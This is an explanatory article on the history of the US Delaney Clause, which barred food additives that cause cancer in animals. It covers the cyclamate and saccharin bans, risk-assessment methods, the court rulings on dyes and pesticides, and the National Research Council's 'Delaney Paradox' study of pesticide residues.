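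Supporters of the clause had not expected this to happen often. In 1957 W. C. Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who wanted carcinogenic additives banned, could name only four direct additives, eight food colours and three classes of contaminant as likely targets. By 1961 his list had grown to 17 additives and 19 dyes. Systematic testing started in the 1960s but concentrated on other chemicals. Of the 540 chemicals the institute was testing in 1975, 94 were pesticides or other farm chemicals and only nine were food additives. Even so, a National Research Council committee later listed 22 intentional additives as suspected or proven animal carcinogens, 20 of which researchers had identified between 1974 and 1980.

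It is hard to say how many more carcinogens they would have found. The biochemist Bruce Ames pointed out in 1984 that the National Cancer Institute had judged 60% of about 200 tested chemicals to be carcinogenic. Laboratories tended to pick suspicious chemicals, so the share among all chemicals was surely lower. But Ames thought that even 10% would cause problems for rules that assume carcinogens are rare. Also in 1984, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed a list of 8,627 chemicals used in food. Ten percent of those would be about 860. The committee found enough data for a complete assessment of only 5% of the list.

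Laboratories got many positive results partly because they used large doses to make up for having few animals. A large dose can cause cancer in a way a small one does not, for instance by injuring an organ so that its cells divide more often to repair it.

In 1973 the FDA accepted an argument of this kind for selenium, a nutrient that livestock need in small amounts. Selenium had produced liver tumours in laboratory animals, but only at doses high enough to scar the liver, and animals whose diet contained less than 0.5 parts per million had no liver damage. The agency ruled that the Delaney Clause did not apply and allowed selenium in feed, and nobody sued. According to Merrill, this was the first time the FDA had knowingly approved adding an animal carcinogen to food despite the clause.

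Toxicologists also found more carcinogens in ordinary food, including aflatoxins, which come from a mould on maize and peanuts, and compounds that form in grilled meat. The epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto estimated in 1981 that diet accounted for nearly a third of cancers, but additives and pesticides together for no more than 1%. When Ames drew similar conclusions, Samuel Epstein and other scientists accused him of playing down the risks of synthetic chemicals. If Doll and Peto were roughly right, the clause could have prevented only a small share of the cancers linked to food, however strictly the FDA enforced it.

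### Cyclamate, 1969

Cyclamate had been sold in the United States since the early 1950s. The Delaney Clause did not at first cover it, because in 1958 experts generally recognised it as safe. Food companies usually mixed ten parts cyclamate with one part saccharin, because each masked the other's aftertaste. In 1969 a study sponsored by Abbott Laboratories, the main manufacturer, found bladder tumours in eight of 240 rats that had eaten large amounts of the mixture.

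HEW Secretary Robert Finch announced in October 1969 that cyclamate would no longer be classed as generally recognised as safe. That made it a food additive, and it appeared to cause cancer. Finch said there was no evidence of cancer in people, but the clause did not require any. The FDA tried for some months to keep cyclamate available as a drug for diabetics and dieters, then banned it completely in 1970.

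The rats had eaten a mixture of cyclamate and saccharin, so the study could not show which sweetener caused the tumours, and later experiments with cyclamate alone mostly failed to produce them. In 1985 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that cyclamate by itself did not appear to cause cancer, although it might strengthen the effect of other carcinogens. Many other countries allow cyclamate, but the FDA has never approved it again. The ban also left American dieters with saccharin as their main artificial sweetener.

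### Saccharin, 1977

Saccharin had been in use since the early 1900s. The FDA took it off the list of safe substances in the early 1970s, after signs of tumours in rats, but let companies keep selling it while scientists did more tests. The decisive test was a Canadian government study of two generations of rats. The second generation was exposed before birth and went on eating saccharin afterwards, which made the study more sensitive than one that began with adult animals. Males of that generation developed malignant bladder tumours on a diet of 5% saccharin, about 125 times the concentration in a diet drink.

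In April 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin in food, drinks, cosmetics and most medicines. Companies could still apply to sell it as a table-top sweetener, but only as a drug and with clinical evidence that it helped people control their weight. The agency could not use any of its usual ways around the clause. Saccharin was plainly an additive, the Canadian study seemed to rule out an impurity as the cause of cancer, and the "no residue" method applied only to livestock. An exception for negligible risks would not have helped either, because the FDA estimated the lifetime risk at roughly 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the level it was then adopting for animal drugs.

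Consumers, manufacturers and doctors who treated diabetic children protested. No other artificial sweetener was on sale, since the FDA had suspended its approval of aspartame in 1975 over doubts about the test records. In November 1977 Congress temporarily barred the FDA from banning saccharin on the basis of the existing animal tests, and ordered studies from the National Academy of Sciences. It also required a label warning that saccharin "has been determined to cause cancer in laboratory animals". By 1988 Congress had renewed the moratorium four times.

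Some critics suspected that the FDA had invoked the Delaney Clause to make it look ridiculous, hoping that Congress would repeal it. The agency cited both the clause and the general requirement that additives be safe, and it could have relied on the general requirement alone. Merrill, who was the FDA's chief counsel for part of this period, thinks it more likely that officials disliked the clause but had run out of excuses for not applying it. He adds that the clause was blamed too much. The FDA has always held that the general safety requirement also bars it from considering an additive's benefits, so repealing the clause would not have allowed the agency to weigh saccharin's risk against its value to diabetics.

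Later research undermined the case for banning saccharin. High doses change the urine of male rats so that crystals form and irritate the bladder, which leads to tumours. Human urine has a different composition, and studies of people who used saccharin did not show a clear increase in bladder cancer. The FDA withdrew its proposed ban in 1991. In 2000 the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, took saccharin off its list of suspected human carcinogens, and Congress repealed the warning label that December. The Delaney Clause, read literally, would still apply to saccharin, because it requires only that an additive cause cancer in an animal.

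The estimate of 1 in 10,000 was also misleading, because it assumed that what happened in the rats would happen in people. A rule that allowed small risks would have led to the same mistake on saccharin as the zero standard did, but the FDA could have revised a risk estimate without waiting for Congress.

Congress had protected one popular product by name and left the clause in place for everything else. Over the next decade it showed little interest in bills to rewrite the food safety law, and almost none of those bills proposed to repeal the clause outright. In Merrill's view, the episode probably convinced some FDA officials that they would have to make the clause workable themselves.

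## The search for a negligible-risk exception, 1980 to 1992

Between 1980 and 1992, the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to exempt very small cancer risks from the Delaney Clause without asking Congress to amend it. The FDA already used a risk of one in a million as its benchmark for livestock drugs, which had a "no residue" exception. The rules for dyes and processed food had no comparable exception, so the agencies argued that one was implicit in the law. Courts let the FDA disregard a carcinogenic impurity in a dye, but they did not let either agency exempt an additive that was itself a carcinogen.

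### From rats to a lifetime risk

Both agencies relied on quantitative risk assessment, which puts a number on the harm a substance may do. Scientists first establish that the substance causes a disease. They then estimate how the risk changes with the dose and how much of the substance people take in, and combine the two estimates.

The relation between dose and risk is the hardest part of assessing a carcinogen. Laboratories give rats the maximum tolerated dose, the most they can take without dying of some other toxic effect, while people may absorb a tiny fraction of that amount. Scientists therefore use a formula to estimate the risk at low doses from the results at high ones. According to Merrill, the FDA's reviewers in the main case of the 1980s used the linearized multistage model, in which the extra risk at a dose *d* is 1 − exp(−(*q*₁*d* + *q*₂*d*² + …)). The model is based on the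 idea that a cell passes through several stages before it becomes cancerous. At low doses the squared and higher terms hardly matter, so the extra risk is close to *q*₁*d*, and halving the dose halves the risk. To be cautious, scientists use the largest value of *q*₁ statistically compatible with the animal results.

Suppose a dye gives tumours to an extra 20% of rats at a daily dose of 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A straight line from that result down to zero implies an extra risk of 0.2% for each milligram per kilogram. On that line, the risk falls to one in a million at 0.0005 milligrams per kilogram, which is 0.03 milligrams a day for a 60-kilogram person. No practical animal test can check whether the line holds at that dose. If the dye has a threshold, the true risk there may be zero.

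A lifetime risk of one in a million is added to the risk a person already has, so someone with a 30% chance of getting cancer would have a 30.0001% chance instead. The figure is also normally an upper limit. The Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief *Cosmetic, Toiletry and Fragrance Association v. Public Citizen* (1988) stressed that the FDA made a worst-case assumption at every stage, so its figures were theoretical and did not predict actual deaths.

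### Hair dye and impurities

In 1980 the FDA used such an estimate to approve lead acetate, the colouring in the hair dye Grecian Formula. Lead causes cancer in animals that eat it, but for colours that people do not swallow, the law counts only tests that are "appropriate" for the way people use the product. A radioactive tracer study found that half a microgram of lead passed through the scalp with each application, compared with at least 35 micrograms normally present in the blood. The FDA put the cancer risk well below one in a million and ruled that the feeding studies were not appropriate for a hair dye. It said such a combination of facts would "rarely, if ever" come up again.

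Impurities were a more common problem, because no manufacturer can make an additive perfectly pure. In the 1960s and 1970s the FDA generally banned any additive that contained a carcinogen, with exceptions for lead and arsenic, which are in almost everything. In 1979 a chemist using a more sensitive form of chromatography reported signs of p-toluidine, an animal carcinogen, in a dye called Green No. 6. Further tests confirmed an average of 393 parts per million, which the older method had missed. Green No. 5, made from Green No. 6, contained between about 0.6 and 2.5 parts per million.

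In 1982 the FDA announced a new policy of applying the Delaney Clause only to an additive as a whole. If the whole additive did not cause cancer in animals, the agency would judge any carcinogenic impurity under the general requirement that additives be safe. It cited better detection and the growing list of known carcinogens, and said it was now confident it could estimate an upper limit on the risk. It approved Green No. 6 the same day.

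Glenn Scott, who represented himself in court, challenged the approval of Green No. 5. He argued that the Delaney Clause barred any dye with a carcinogenic impurity, and that nobody could establish a safe level of a carcinogen. The FDA had estimated that users would absorb at most 50 billionths of a gram of the impurity, p-toluidine, a day on average. Two methods of extrapolation put the lifetime risk from this exposure at 1 in 30 million and 1 in 300 million. The Sixth Circuit upheld the approval in *Scott v. Food and Drug Administration* (1984). The court noted that Congress had listed impurities among the factors for the FDA to consider under the general safety requirement but had not mentioned them in the Delaney Clause.

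This reading fits the text but is hard to reconcile with the science behind the ban. If p-toluidine has no safe dose, a dye that contains it must cause some cancer too, as the D.C. Circuit later acknowledged. Better chemical analysis had revealed the p-toluidine in Green No. 5, but the dye stayed legal because it contained too little of the impurity for a test on a few hundred animals to detect the effect.

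### Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19

The impurities policy did not apply when the dye itself caused tumours. In 1982 and 1983 the FDA concluded that six dyes did, and its food safety centre and commissioner recommended banning all six. The cosmetics industry's trade association appealed to the White House budget office and to Margaret Heckler, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, arguing that the risks from five of the dyes were too small to matter.

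Scientists at the centre replied that nobody could calculate those risks. The dyes were complex mixtures, and researchers did not know which component caused cancer or how fast it passed through the skin. In June 1985 the FDA referred the question to a panel of government scientists from outside the centre. The panel decided that the risks could be calculated, and estimated that external use carried a lifetime cancer risk of at most one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19.

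The FDA approved both dyes in August 1986, calling the risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk". It conceded that a literal reading of the Delaney Clause would forbid this, but claimed an "inherent authority" to disregard de minimis risks, which it defined as those below one in a million. In December 1985 it had used a similar argument to keep allowing methylene chloride, a carcinogenic solvent, in decaffeinated coffee.

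If every American of the time had used Orange No. 17 for a lifetime, the panel's figure would imply about a 1% chance of one extra case of cancer. The same calculation for Red No. 19 gives about 27 extra cases. The government's lawyers told the Supreme Court that in all likelihood neither dye would ever give anyone cancer. For Red No. 19, that claim depends on the true risk being well below the worst case, or on few people using the dye.

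Merrill points out that the FDA's threshold left the clause with no effect. An additive with a risk above one in a million already failed the general safety requirement, and one with a lower risk was now exempt from the ban. Richard Cooper, another former chief counsel of the FDA, wrote in *Regulation* that officials had considered but rejected a stricter threshold, such as one in 100 million, which would have kept some role for the clause. By the panel's figures, a threshold of one in 100 million would have exempted Orange No. 17 but not Red No. 19.

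### Public Citizen v. Young

Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued the FDA. It did not dispute that the risks were tiny, so the D.C. Circuit had to decide only whether the law allowed them. Judge Stephen Williams began the court's opinion by agreeing that they were trivial. According to comparisons supplied by the industry, eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin every 250 days carries a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. Spending 1,000 minutes a year in Denver instead of Washington carries the same risk, because Denver's altitude means more cosmic radiation. The risk from Red No. 19 was one in nine million, and the risk from Orange No. 17 was one in 19 billion.

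Courts often allow agencies to ignore trifles. In an air pollution case in 1979, Judge Leventhal had presumed that an agency can exempt trivial matters "unless Congress has been extraordinarily rigid". The presumption is partly meant to save agencies work, but Williams noted that the FDA had to do extra work to show that the risks were trivial. He gave more weight to avoiding absurd results, including results that defeat the purpose of the law. He called it "a clear loss for safety" if a manufacturer that could not use a dye with a cancer risk of one in 20 million switched to a dye that did not cause cancer but had a one in 10 million risk of some other toxic effect.

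He nevertheless found that Congress had been extraordinarily rigid. Congress had given the FDA discretion over every other hazard but none over a dye the agency found to induce cancer. The House committee had also rejected proposals to permit minute amounts of a carcinogen.

The FDA's defenders answered that the committee had been considering thresholds, whereas the agency was relying on estimates of very small risks. Williams thought this made their case worse, because if Congress would not let the FDA approve a dose the agency believed to be harmless, it could hardly have meant to allow one with a real risk, however small.

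The industry also warned that the same reading would wreck the food supply. By 1978 scientists had linked more than 500 substances to cancer in animals, and the industry's list of suspect food ingredients included vitamins C and D, calcium and protein. Williams replied that the case concerned only colours, that food law exempted substances generally recognised as safe, and that Congress would presumably intervene if a court banned essential foods.

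While the case was under way, the FDA added a second argument: that "induce cancer" was a term of art, and that a substance with only a trivial risk did not induce cancer in the legal sense. The court dismissed this briefly. The agency had originally defended the animal tests as state of the art and concluded that both dyes caused tumours. It could not now argue that the dyes had not induced cancer in the rats because the risk to people was small.

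The court ruled against the FDA "with some reluctance". Congress had expected the agency to return to it if the rule produced bad results, Williams wrote, and "that moment may well have arrived". The trade association asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. The Department of Justice was troubled by the ruling but advised against a review, partly because the ruling covered only colours and the EPA was still working out its own position on pesticides. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1988.

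### When "safe" does not mean free of risk

Courts had read other health laws more flexibly. In the benzene case of 1980, the Supreme Court considered a rule that cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had assumed that some cases of leukaemia might occur at 10 parts per million and that a lower limit might prevent some of them, but it had not found that this level caused the disease. The law required standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces. The Court held that the agency first had to find that existing workplaces were unsafe, since "safe" did not mean "risk-free".

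The D.C. Circuit took a similar view of vinyl chloride, a carcinogenic gas used to make plastic, a few months before it decided the dye case. The Clean Air Act required emission limits with "an ample margin of safety". In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. EPA* (1987), Judge Robert Bork accepted that scientists could not identify a completely safe level of exposure to a carcinogen. The court told the EPA to decide what level of risk was acceptable, rather than read "safe" as free of risk, which would have required the agency to forbid all emissions. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the case, the agency had to make this decision on health grounds, without considering cost or feasibility.

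The D.C. Circuit treated dyes more strictly because of how Congress had written the statutes, not because it thought cancer from dyes was worse or held a different view of the science. Congress had left the word "safe" open to agency interpretation in the workplace and clean air laws, but in the Delaney Clause it had specified a finding that made a substance unsafe.

### The EPA's policy and *Les v. Reilly*

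The EPA took over the regulation of pesticide residues from the FDA in 1970. A carcinogenic pesticide that became more concentrated during processing needed separate approval for the processed food, and the Delaney Clause prohibited that approval. Bauer (1997), in *The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996*, explains that the ban extended to the raw crop as well. Farmers often do not know whether their crop will be sold fresh or canned, so if the EPA could not approve the residue in the processed food, it generally refused to allow the pesticide on the raw crop or register it for that use. The clause could therefore keep a pesticide off a crop entirely, even though the laws on pesticide registration and on raw crops required the EPA to weigh risks against benefits.

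In October 1988, after a National Research Council study recommended a negligible-risk standard for all food, the EPA announced that it would approve carcinogenic residues in processed food if the lifetime risk was below one in a million. It said it might also approve a riskier pesticide if the benefits were large enough. This second exception went beyond the de minimis doctrine, which, according to the D.C. Circuit, does not let an agency waive a rule merely because the costs exceed the benefits.

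John Moore, the EPA's acting deputy administrator, called the policy a "common-sense approach" that would let farmers use newer and less hazardous pesticides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Lifts Ban on Carcinogenic Farm Pesticides*. The agency knew about the dye ruling but relied on the court's statement that the ruling covered only colours. Moore still expected a lawsuit, saying in the Christian Science Monitor's *EPA loosens rule on pesticides in food* that it was "probably unrealistic to believe we won't be challenged."

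In May 1989 the State of California, Public Citizen, the Natural Resources Defense Council, the AFL-CIO union federation and several individuals petitioned the EPA to revoke its approvals for seven carcinogenic pesticides. The agency agreed to withdraw some of them but kept others, and the petitioners went to court over four:

- benomyl, a fungicide, in raisins and tomato products
- mancozeb, a fungicide, in raisins and in the bran and flour of several grains
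- phosmet, an insecticide, in cottonseed oil
- trifluralin, a weedkiller, in peppermint and spearmint oils

In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit set aside the EPA's decision on all four pesticides. Judge Schroeder found the clause's language "clear and mandatory" and saw no reason to read it differently for food than for colours. Agencies had interpreted the clause strictly for 30 years, and Congress had re-enacted the surrounding provisions several times without objecting.

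The EPA argued that Congress had not been thinking about pesticides when it passed the clause. Schroeder answered that Aramite, whose approval had prompted Delaney's campaign, was a pesticide. His answer is weaker than it sounds, because Delaney had attacked the tolerance for raw crops, and Congress left pesticides on raw crops out of the clause. The court had a better argument in the flow-through provision, which Congress had written specifically for pesticides in processed food. These four residues fell outside its exemption.

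Finally, the EPA argued that its policy made more sense. Whether a residue becomes concentrated in processing has little to do with how dangerous it is, so the clause could ban a weak carcinogen while a stronger one stayed legal. Schroeder did not dispute this, but she wrote, "If there is to be a change, it is for Congress to direct."

The EPA wanted to appeal, but the Solicitor General, who decides which cases the government takes to the Supreme Court, declined. The pesticide manufacturers' association petitioned the Court instead. While that petition was pending, the EPA said in its *Request for Comment on Petition to Modify Policy on Pesticide Tolerances* (1993) that the ruling would require it to revoke or deny approval for dozens of pesticide uses. Bauer reports that the decision affected about 35 of the roughly 300 pesticides used on food crops. The Supreme Court refused to hear the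 case in 1993.

### The case for reading the ban literally

The agencies had a reasonable policy, but the courts were probably right that only Congress could adopt it. Cooper thought the FDA's approach to small risks was sound but still wanted Congress to make the decision. He warned that an agency that abandoned a settled interpretation on its own risked its credibility as well as defeat in court. In 1985 the House Committee on Government Operations had concluded that the FDA was breaking the law by not banning the dyes, and no member of either party objected.

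A literal ban also protects an agency from pressure to produce a convenient risk estimate. Under the Delaney Clause, officials could still argue about whether a rat had cancer, but they gained nothing by lowering an estimate of human exposure. Cooper cites overwhelming evidence that Heckler or her immediate staff overruled the FDA's food safety centre on the dyes, and Merrill adds that the White House budget office appears to have played a significant part. According to a later congressional report, the Department of Justice insisted that the commissioner withdraw his statements that the dyes induced cancer. The Los Angeles Times' *Opening the Door for Carcinogens* raised a similar concern about pesticides in 1989, objecting that the new policy gave broad discretion to a "highly politicized" EPA.

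The estimates were uncertain enough for this to matter. Two accepted methods gave risks for Green No. 5 that differed tenfold, and the FDA's own scientists had said that nobody could calculate a risk for the dyes. If the panel had underestimated the risk from Orange No. 17 by a factor of 1,000, the true risk would still have been only one in 19 million, but a tenfold underestimate would have put Red No. 19 over the FDA's limit. The panel's cautious assumptions made an underestimate less likely, but they could not correct for an unidentified carcinogenic component.

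These are better reasons for Congress to keep control of the exception than to have none. Congress could have set the permitted risk itself, specified how to calculate it and required independent scientists to do the work. In 1989 President Bush proposed a negligible-risk standard for pesticides in all food. Both chambers had bills to create one when the Ninth Circuit ruled, but none had passed.

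## How the ban protected older and riskier pesticides

In 1987 the National Research Council recommended a negligible-risk standard for pesticides. It estimated that even strict enforcement of the Delaney Clause would leave almost half of the cancer risk from pesticide residues in the American diet, while a one-in-a-million risk limit on every food would remove nearly all of it. The subtitle of its study, *The Delaney Paradox*, refers to the finding that a zero standard for some residues could leave more cancer risk in the diet than a small non-zero standard for all of them.

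The EPA had requested the study in February 1985. It had approved many older pesticides without adequate cancer tests, and manufacturers were now sending in the missing data. The data were likely to show that many products already in use were carcinogens, and the agency had no settled policy for applying the clause to them.

The committee had 17 members, mostly academics, along with a few people from the pesticide industry and Richard Merrill, the former FDA counsel. Several pesticide manufacturers helped pay for the report. One of them, Rhône-Poulenc, made the fungicide that is the study's most striking example of a low-risk product kept off the market. However, the committee based its risk estimates on the EPA's data, which it did not adjust.

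### How the committee estimated the risk

The EPA had listed 53 of the 289 pesticides used on food as known or suspected carcinogens, including some that had caused only benign tumours. The committee could model only 28 of the 53, because the EPA had not estimated the potency of most of the others. *Estimates of Dietary Oncogenic Risks*, a chapter of the National Academies' study, describes the method. For each pesticide, the committee multiplied the amount of each food people eat by the residue on that food, added up the results, and multiplied the total by the pesticide's potency.

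The estimated exposure to linuron, a weedkiller, was 0.00465 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. Multiplying this by linuron's potency of 0.328 gives a lifetime cancer risk of about 0.0015, or 1 in 660.

That figure is a worst case. The committee assumed that every residue was at the legal maximum, that farmers treated every acre of every crop on which they could use the pesticide, and that people ate the food for 70 years. Actual residues were usually lower, but the estimates left out drinking water, possible interactions between pesticides, and the 25 suspected carcinogens that the committee could not model.

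The 28 estimates add up to 5.8 in 1,000. The committee used this total only as a baseline for comparing policies and warned that it was not any person's actual risk. Linuron accounted for about a quarter of the total, largely because its legal limits were high. Some of the reductions that the study calculated from legal limits would therefore have been much smaller in practice, because the residues were rarely present at those limits.

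Only about 20% of the estimated risk came from processed food. Another 35% came from the raw forms of the same crops, and the remaining 45% from foods that the EPA considered to have no processed form, including meat, milk and many fruits and vegetables.

### Four possible rules

The committee then calculated what would happen if the EPA applied each of four rules to all existing tolerances at once:

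- **Zero risk, all food.** The EPA revokes every food tolerance for every carcinogenic pesticide.
- **Zero risk, processed food.** If a carcinogenic pesticide leaves any residue in a processed food, the EPA revokes its tolerances for both that food and the raw crop. Foods with no processed form are still subject to the weighing of risks and benefits.
- **One in a million, all food.** The EPA adds up the risk from a pesticide on the raw and processed forms of a crop. If the total exceeds one in a million, it revokes all the pesticide's tolerances for that crop.
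- **One in a million, processed food.** The EPA counts only the risk from the processed forms, but revokes the tolerances for the raw crop as well if that risk exceeds one in a million.

The National Research Council obtained these results:

| Rule | Reduction in estimated cancer risk | Share of carcinogenic pesticides' tolerances revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Zero risk, all food | 100% | 100% |
| Zero risk, processed food | 55% | 51% |
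| One in a million, all food | 98% | 32% |
| One in a million, processed food | 36% | 12% |

The risk reductions are for the 28 pesticides in the model. The shares of tolerances cover all 53 suspected carcinogens under the zero-risk rules, but only those 28 pesticides under the one-in-a-million rules.

The zero-risk rule for processed food was stricter than the actual law, because under the flow-through provision the Delaney Clause applied only when processing raised a residue above the limit for the raw crop. The 55% figure is therefore the most the clause could have achieved.

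A limit of one in a million on all food would have removed so much risk because a few uses caused most of it. Ten pesticides on 15 foods accounted for nearly 80% of the total. Cotton, whose seeds supply cooking oil, is an extreme case. Either zero-risk rule would have ended the use of insecticides that made up 80% of treatments on cotton. The one-in-a-million limit would have ended the use of only chlordimeform, which accounted for 9% of treatments but 99% of the estimated risk from cotton insecticides.

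The limit applied separately to each pesticide on each crop, so the remaining risks could still add up, to about 90 in a million by the committee's worst-case figures. In estimating a 98% reduction, the committee also assumed that the EPA would ignore a pesticide's benefits once its risk exceeded the limit. It expected the agency to make exceptions in practice, which would make the reduction smaller, but it still expected a consistent one-in-a-million limit to remove more risk than a zero-risk limit for processed food alone.

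### Strict rules for new pesticides

By 1987 the EPA had never used the Delaney Clause to revoke an existing tolerance, usually because it lacked acceptable data on whether the pesticide caused cancer or became concentrated in processing. It was much stricter with new products. Since 1978 it had refused every application for a processed-food tolerance when the pesticide's active ingredient was itself a carcinogen.

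In 1983 Rhône-Poulenc applied to sell fosetyl Al, a fungicide already widely used in Europe, to American hop growers. The chemical was a weak carcinogen in animals, and its residues became more concentrated as the hops dried, so the EPA refused the application. The agency put the added cancer risk at 1 in 100 million or less. Growers were already using older fungicides called EBDCs on hops, with an estimated risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. The refusal protected the market for these older products, which were at least 1,000 times as risky by the EPA's estimates. The Delaney Clause had once protected the existing suppliers of DES, the cattle hormone, in much the same way.

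Other refusals are easier to defend. The EPA turned down permethrin, an insecticide, for most tomatoes when the estimated risk was 1 in 10,000. It refused another insecticide, amitraz, on apples but allowed it on pears, because its guidelines recognised processed forms of apples but not of pears.

More than 90% of the estimated risk came from tolerances granted before 1978. This alone does not show that the clause did harm, because a strict rule for new products should leave most of the remaining risk with old ones. The newer carcinogens also tended to be less risky. The clause did harm when it kept out a product that would have replaced a more dangerous one, as it did with hops.

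The EPA gave the committee a list of ten pesticides whose makers seemed to have withdrawn applications, or never filed them, because of the Delaney Clause. In *The Delaney Clause* (1991), the agricultural economists Szmedra and Ferguson argued that the high cost of producing safety data left companies little reason to develop a pesticide that showed any sign of causing cancer, even if it could replace a riskier one. They concluded that the clause had slowed the development of safer pesticides.

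This is plausible, but fungicides were hard to replace for other reasons too. Chemicals that kill fungi are often toxic to genetic material, which makes it hard to find one that does not cause cancer. Companies spent 14% of their pesticide research budgets on fungicides, about twice fungicides' share of sales. Even so, only four fungicides registered since 1972 had won more than 5% of the market for any food crop. The older ones were cheap and still worked well, while fungi had begun to resist many of the newer ones.

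### Replacing one fungicide with another

Extending the ban to old pesticides could also have increased the risk if the EPA had done it one product at a time. About 90% of the fungicides used in agriculture, by weight, caused tumours in animals, and many could replace one another. A farmer who lost one carcinogenic fungicide would often have switched to another, which could have been riskier.

Suppose plum growers use two carcinogenic fungicides, each on half of the crop. Both become more concentrated when plums are dried into prunes, so the Delaney Clause applies. The weaker carcinogen would give people a lifetime cancer risk of 2 in a million if growers used it on all plums, and the stronger one would give them 10 in a million. With each on half of the crop, the average risk is 6 in a million.

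The EPA finishes reviewing the weaker fungicide first and bans it. All of its users switch to the stronger one, and the average risk rises to 10 in a million. If the EPA had banned the stronger one first, the average risk would have fallen to 2 in a million. In general, if a share *s* of the crop moves from a fungicide with risk *r*₁ to one with risk *r*₂, the average risk changes by *s*(*r*₂ − *r*₁). In the first case, the change is 0.5 × (10 − 2), an increase of 4 in a million.

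If the EPA bans both, the cancer risk falls to zero, but growers have no fungicide. Suppose a company then develops a third fungicide with a risk of 0.5 in a million. Under a one-in-a-million standard, the EPA could ban both old products and approve the new one, reducing the risk from 6 in a million to 0.5. The Delaney Clause would require the agency to refuse the new product. In the D.C. Circuit's example, a manufacturer that switched dyes traded a risk of cancer for a risk of another disease, but with the plums the clause can increase the risk of cancer itself.

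Another chapter of the study, the National Academies' *Comparing the Impact of the Scenarios*, reports similar calculations for real fungicides. The committee removed one fungicide or group of fungicides from a crop, assigned the treated acres to likely replacements, and estimated the risk again. This time it accounted for how many acres farmers actually treated.

| Fungicide removed | Crop | Assumed replacement | Change in fungicide risk from the crop |
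|---|---|---|---|
| Benomyl | Apples | Half captan, half mancozeb | +26% |
| Benomyl | Peanuts | Chlorothalonil | +15% |
| EBDCs | Tomatoes | Half captafol, half chlorothalonil | +46% |
| EBDCs | Apples | 60% captan, 40% benomyl | −33% |
| EBDCs | Potatoes | Chlorothalonil | −62% |

The effect on risk depended on the order in which the EPA acted and on what farmers used instead. Removing EBDC fungicides would have greatly reduced the risk from potatoes but raised the risk from tomatoes. The EPA was due to consider fungicides in the order in which it received data on them, regardless of how dangerous they were. Benomyl came first because scientists had studied it thoroughly, even though it had the lowest estimated risk of the nine fungicides on the agency's schedule.

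Any standard can have this problem if regulators consider one pesticide at a time. A one-in-a-million risk limit would at first have removed only one fungicide, mancozeb, from potatoes. Farmers would then have used more of the others, probably pushing each past the limit in turn until no carcinogenic fungicide was left. For a crop like potatoes, the negligible-risk standard might eventually have had the same result as a zero-tolerance standard.

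The committee suggested lowering the tolerances for all carcinogenic fungicides on a crop together, so that farmers would gain nothing by switching from one to another. It estimated that this could reduce the cancer risk from fungicides by up to 50% with only minor changes for farmers. Part of that reduction might also have been only in the estimated risk, because the tolerances for many older fungicides were well above the residues on properly treated crops. Lowering a tolerance reduces the estimated risk even if the actual residue stays the same.

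### How much of the paradox came from zero

In the study's model, a one-in-a-million limit on all food removes 98% of the estimated risk, compared with 55% under the Delaney Clause. The whole difference comes from covering more food. When the coverage is the same, a zero limit removes more of the risk (100% against 98% for all food, and 55% against 36% for processed food). Extending the one-in-a-million limit from processed food to all food raises the reduction from 36% to 98%. These results therefore don't show that allowing a small risk protects people better than allowing none.

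The Delaney Clause applied to perhaps 80 of 8,000 food uses of pesticides, according to *The Nation's New Pesticide Law*, published by the environmental advocacy group EWG. The committee expected it to reach several hundred more as data came in, but the line between raw and processed food would still have been arbitrary. The committee found no scientific reason for treating the two differently. The EPA classed salami and cheese as raw products, and it recognised no processed form of raspberries, although people make them into jam. Outside the clause, the EPA could weigh a pesticide's benefits against its risks, and it had let some pesticides with estimated risks as high as 1 in 10,000 stay in use.

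The four scenarios omit the effects of switching between pesticides, but these effects also came largely from uneven enforcement. If the EPA had banned every carcinogenic fungicide on apples at once, farmers could not have replaced benomyl with a more dangerous carcinogen. If it had banned EBDCs on hops when it refused fosetyl Al, the refusal would not have protected EBDCs.

However, applying a zero-tolerance standard to all food would have been expensive. It would have ended the use of products that accounted for 45% of farmers' spending on herbicides, insecticides and fungicides, and 90% of their spending on fungicides alone. Maize and soybean growers had good alternatives, but potato growers would have lost the fungicides used in 91% of their treatments, and apple growers in the Southeast had no adequate alternatives for controlling some diseases. Spending is only a rough measure of the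 loss because it does not show how well the next-best method would work.

Most of this cost would have added very little safety. Under the one-in-a-million limit on all food, the EPA would have revoked about a third of the tolerances for the 28 pesticides and removed 98% of the estimated risk. Reaching zero would have meant revoking the other two-thirds to remove the last 2%. Even that might not have made food safer overall. The study counted only cancer risks from residues, and one of the potato fungicides that did not cause cancer was toxic in other ways.

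The zero standard also made poor use of the EPA's time. Agency staff spent long periods trying to decide whether a pesticide was a carcinogen, and whether a risk was zero or just too small to detect. A negligible-risk standard would have let them concentrate on the largest risks first.

In *Pesticide Regulation Issues*, Osteen criticises standards based only on risk, including the Delaney Clause, because they do not let regulators compare a pesticide with its alternatives. He argues that this can increase risks to health or the environment, as well as the cost of growing food. His objection also applies to the committee's one-in-a-million scenarios, in which regulators would ban a pesticide above the limit even if farmers replaced it with something more dangerous.

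The strictness of the zero standard was probably also one reason its coverage was uneven. Congress had excluded raw crops because it believed farmers needed pesticides, and it suspended the saccharin ban when the public objected. The stricter a rule is, the more reason legislators and agencies have to exempt products that people already depend on, and those exemptions favour old products over new ones. A zero standard for every pesticide on every food would have avoided the paradox, but Congress would probably not have passed it, or kept it once farmers began losing crops.

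The committee called the elimination of carcinogenic residues "an appropriate aspiration of regulation", but wanted the EPA to start with the pesticides and foods that carried the most risk. It also refused to endorse a negligible-risk standard unless the standard applied to all pesticides, old and new, and to all forms of food.

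## The 1996 reform and what remains of the ban

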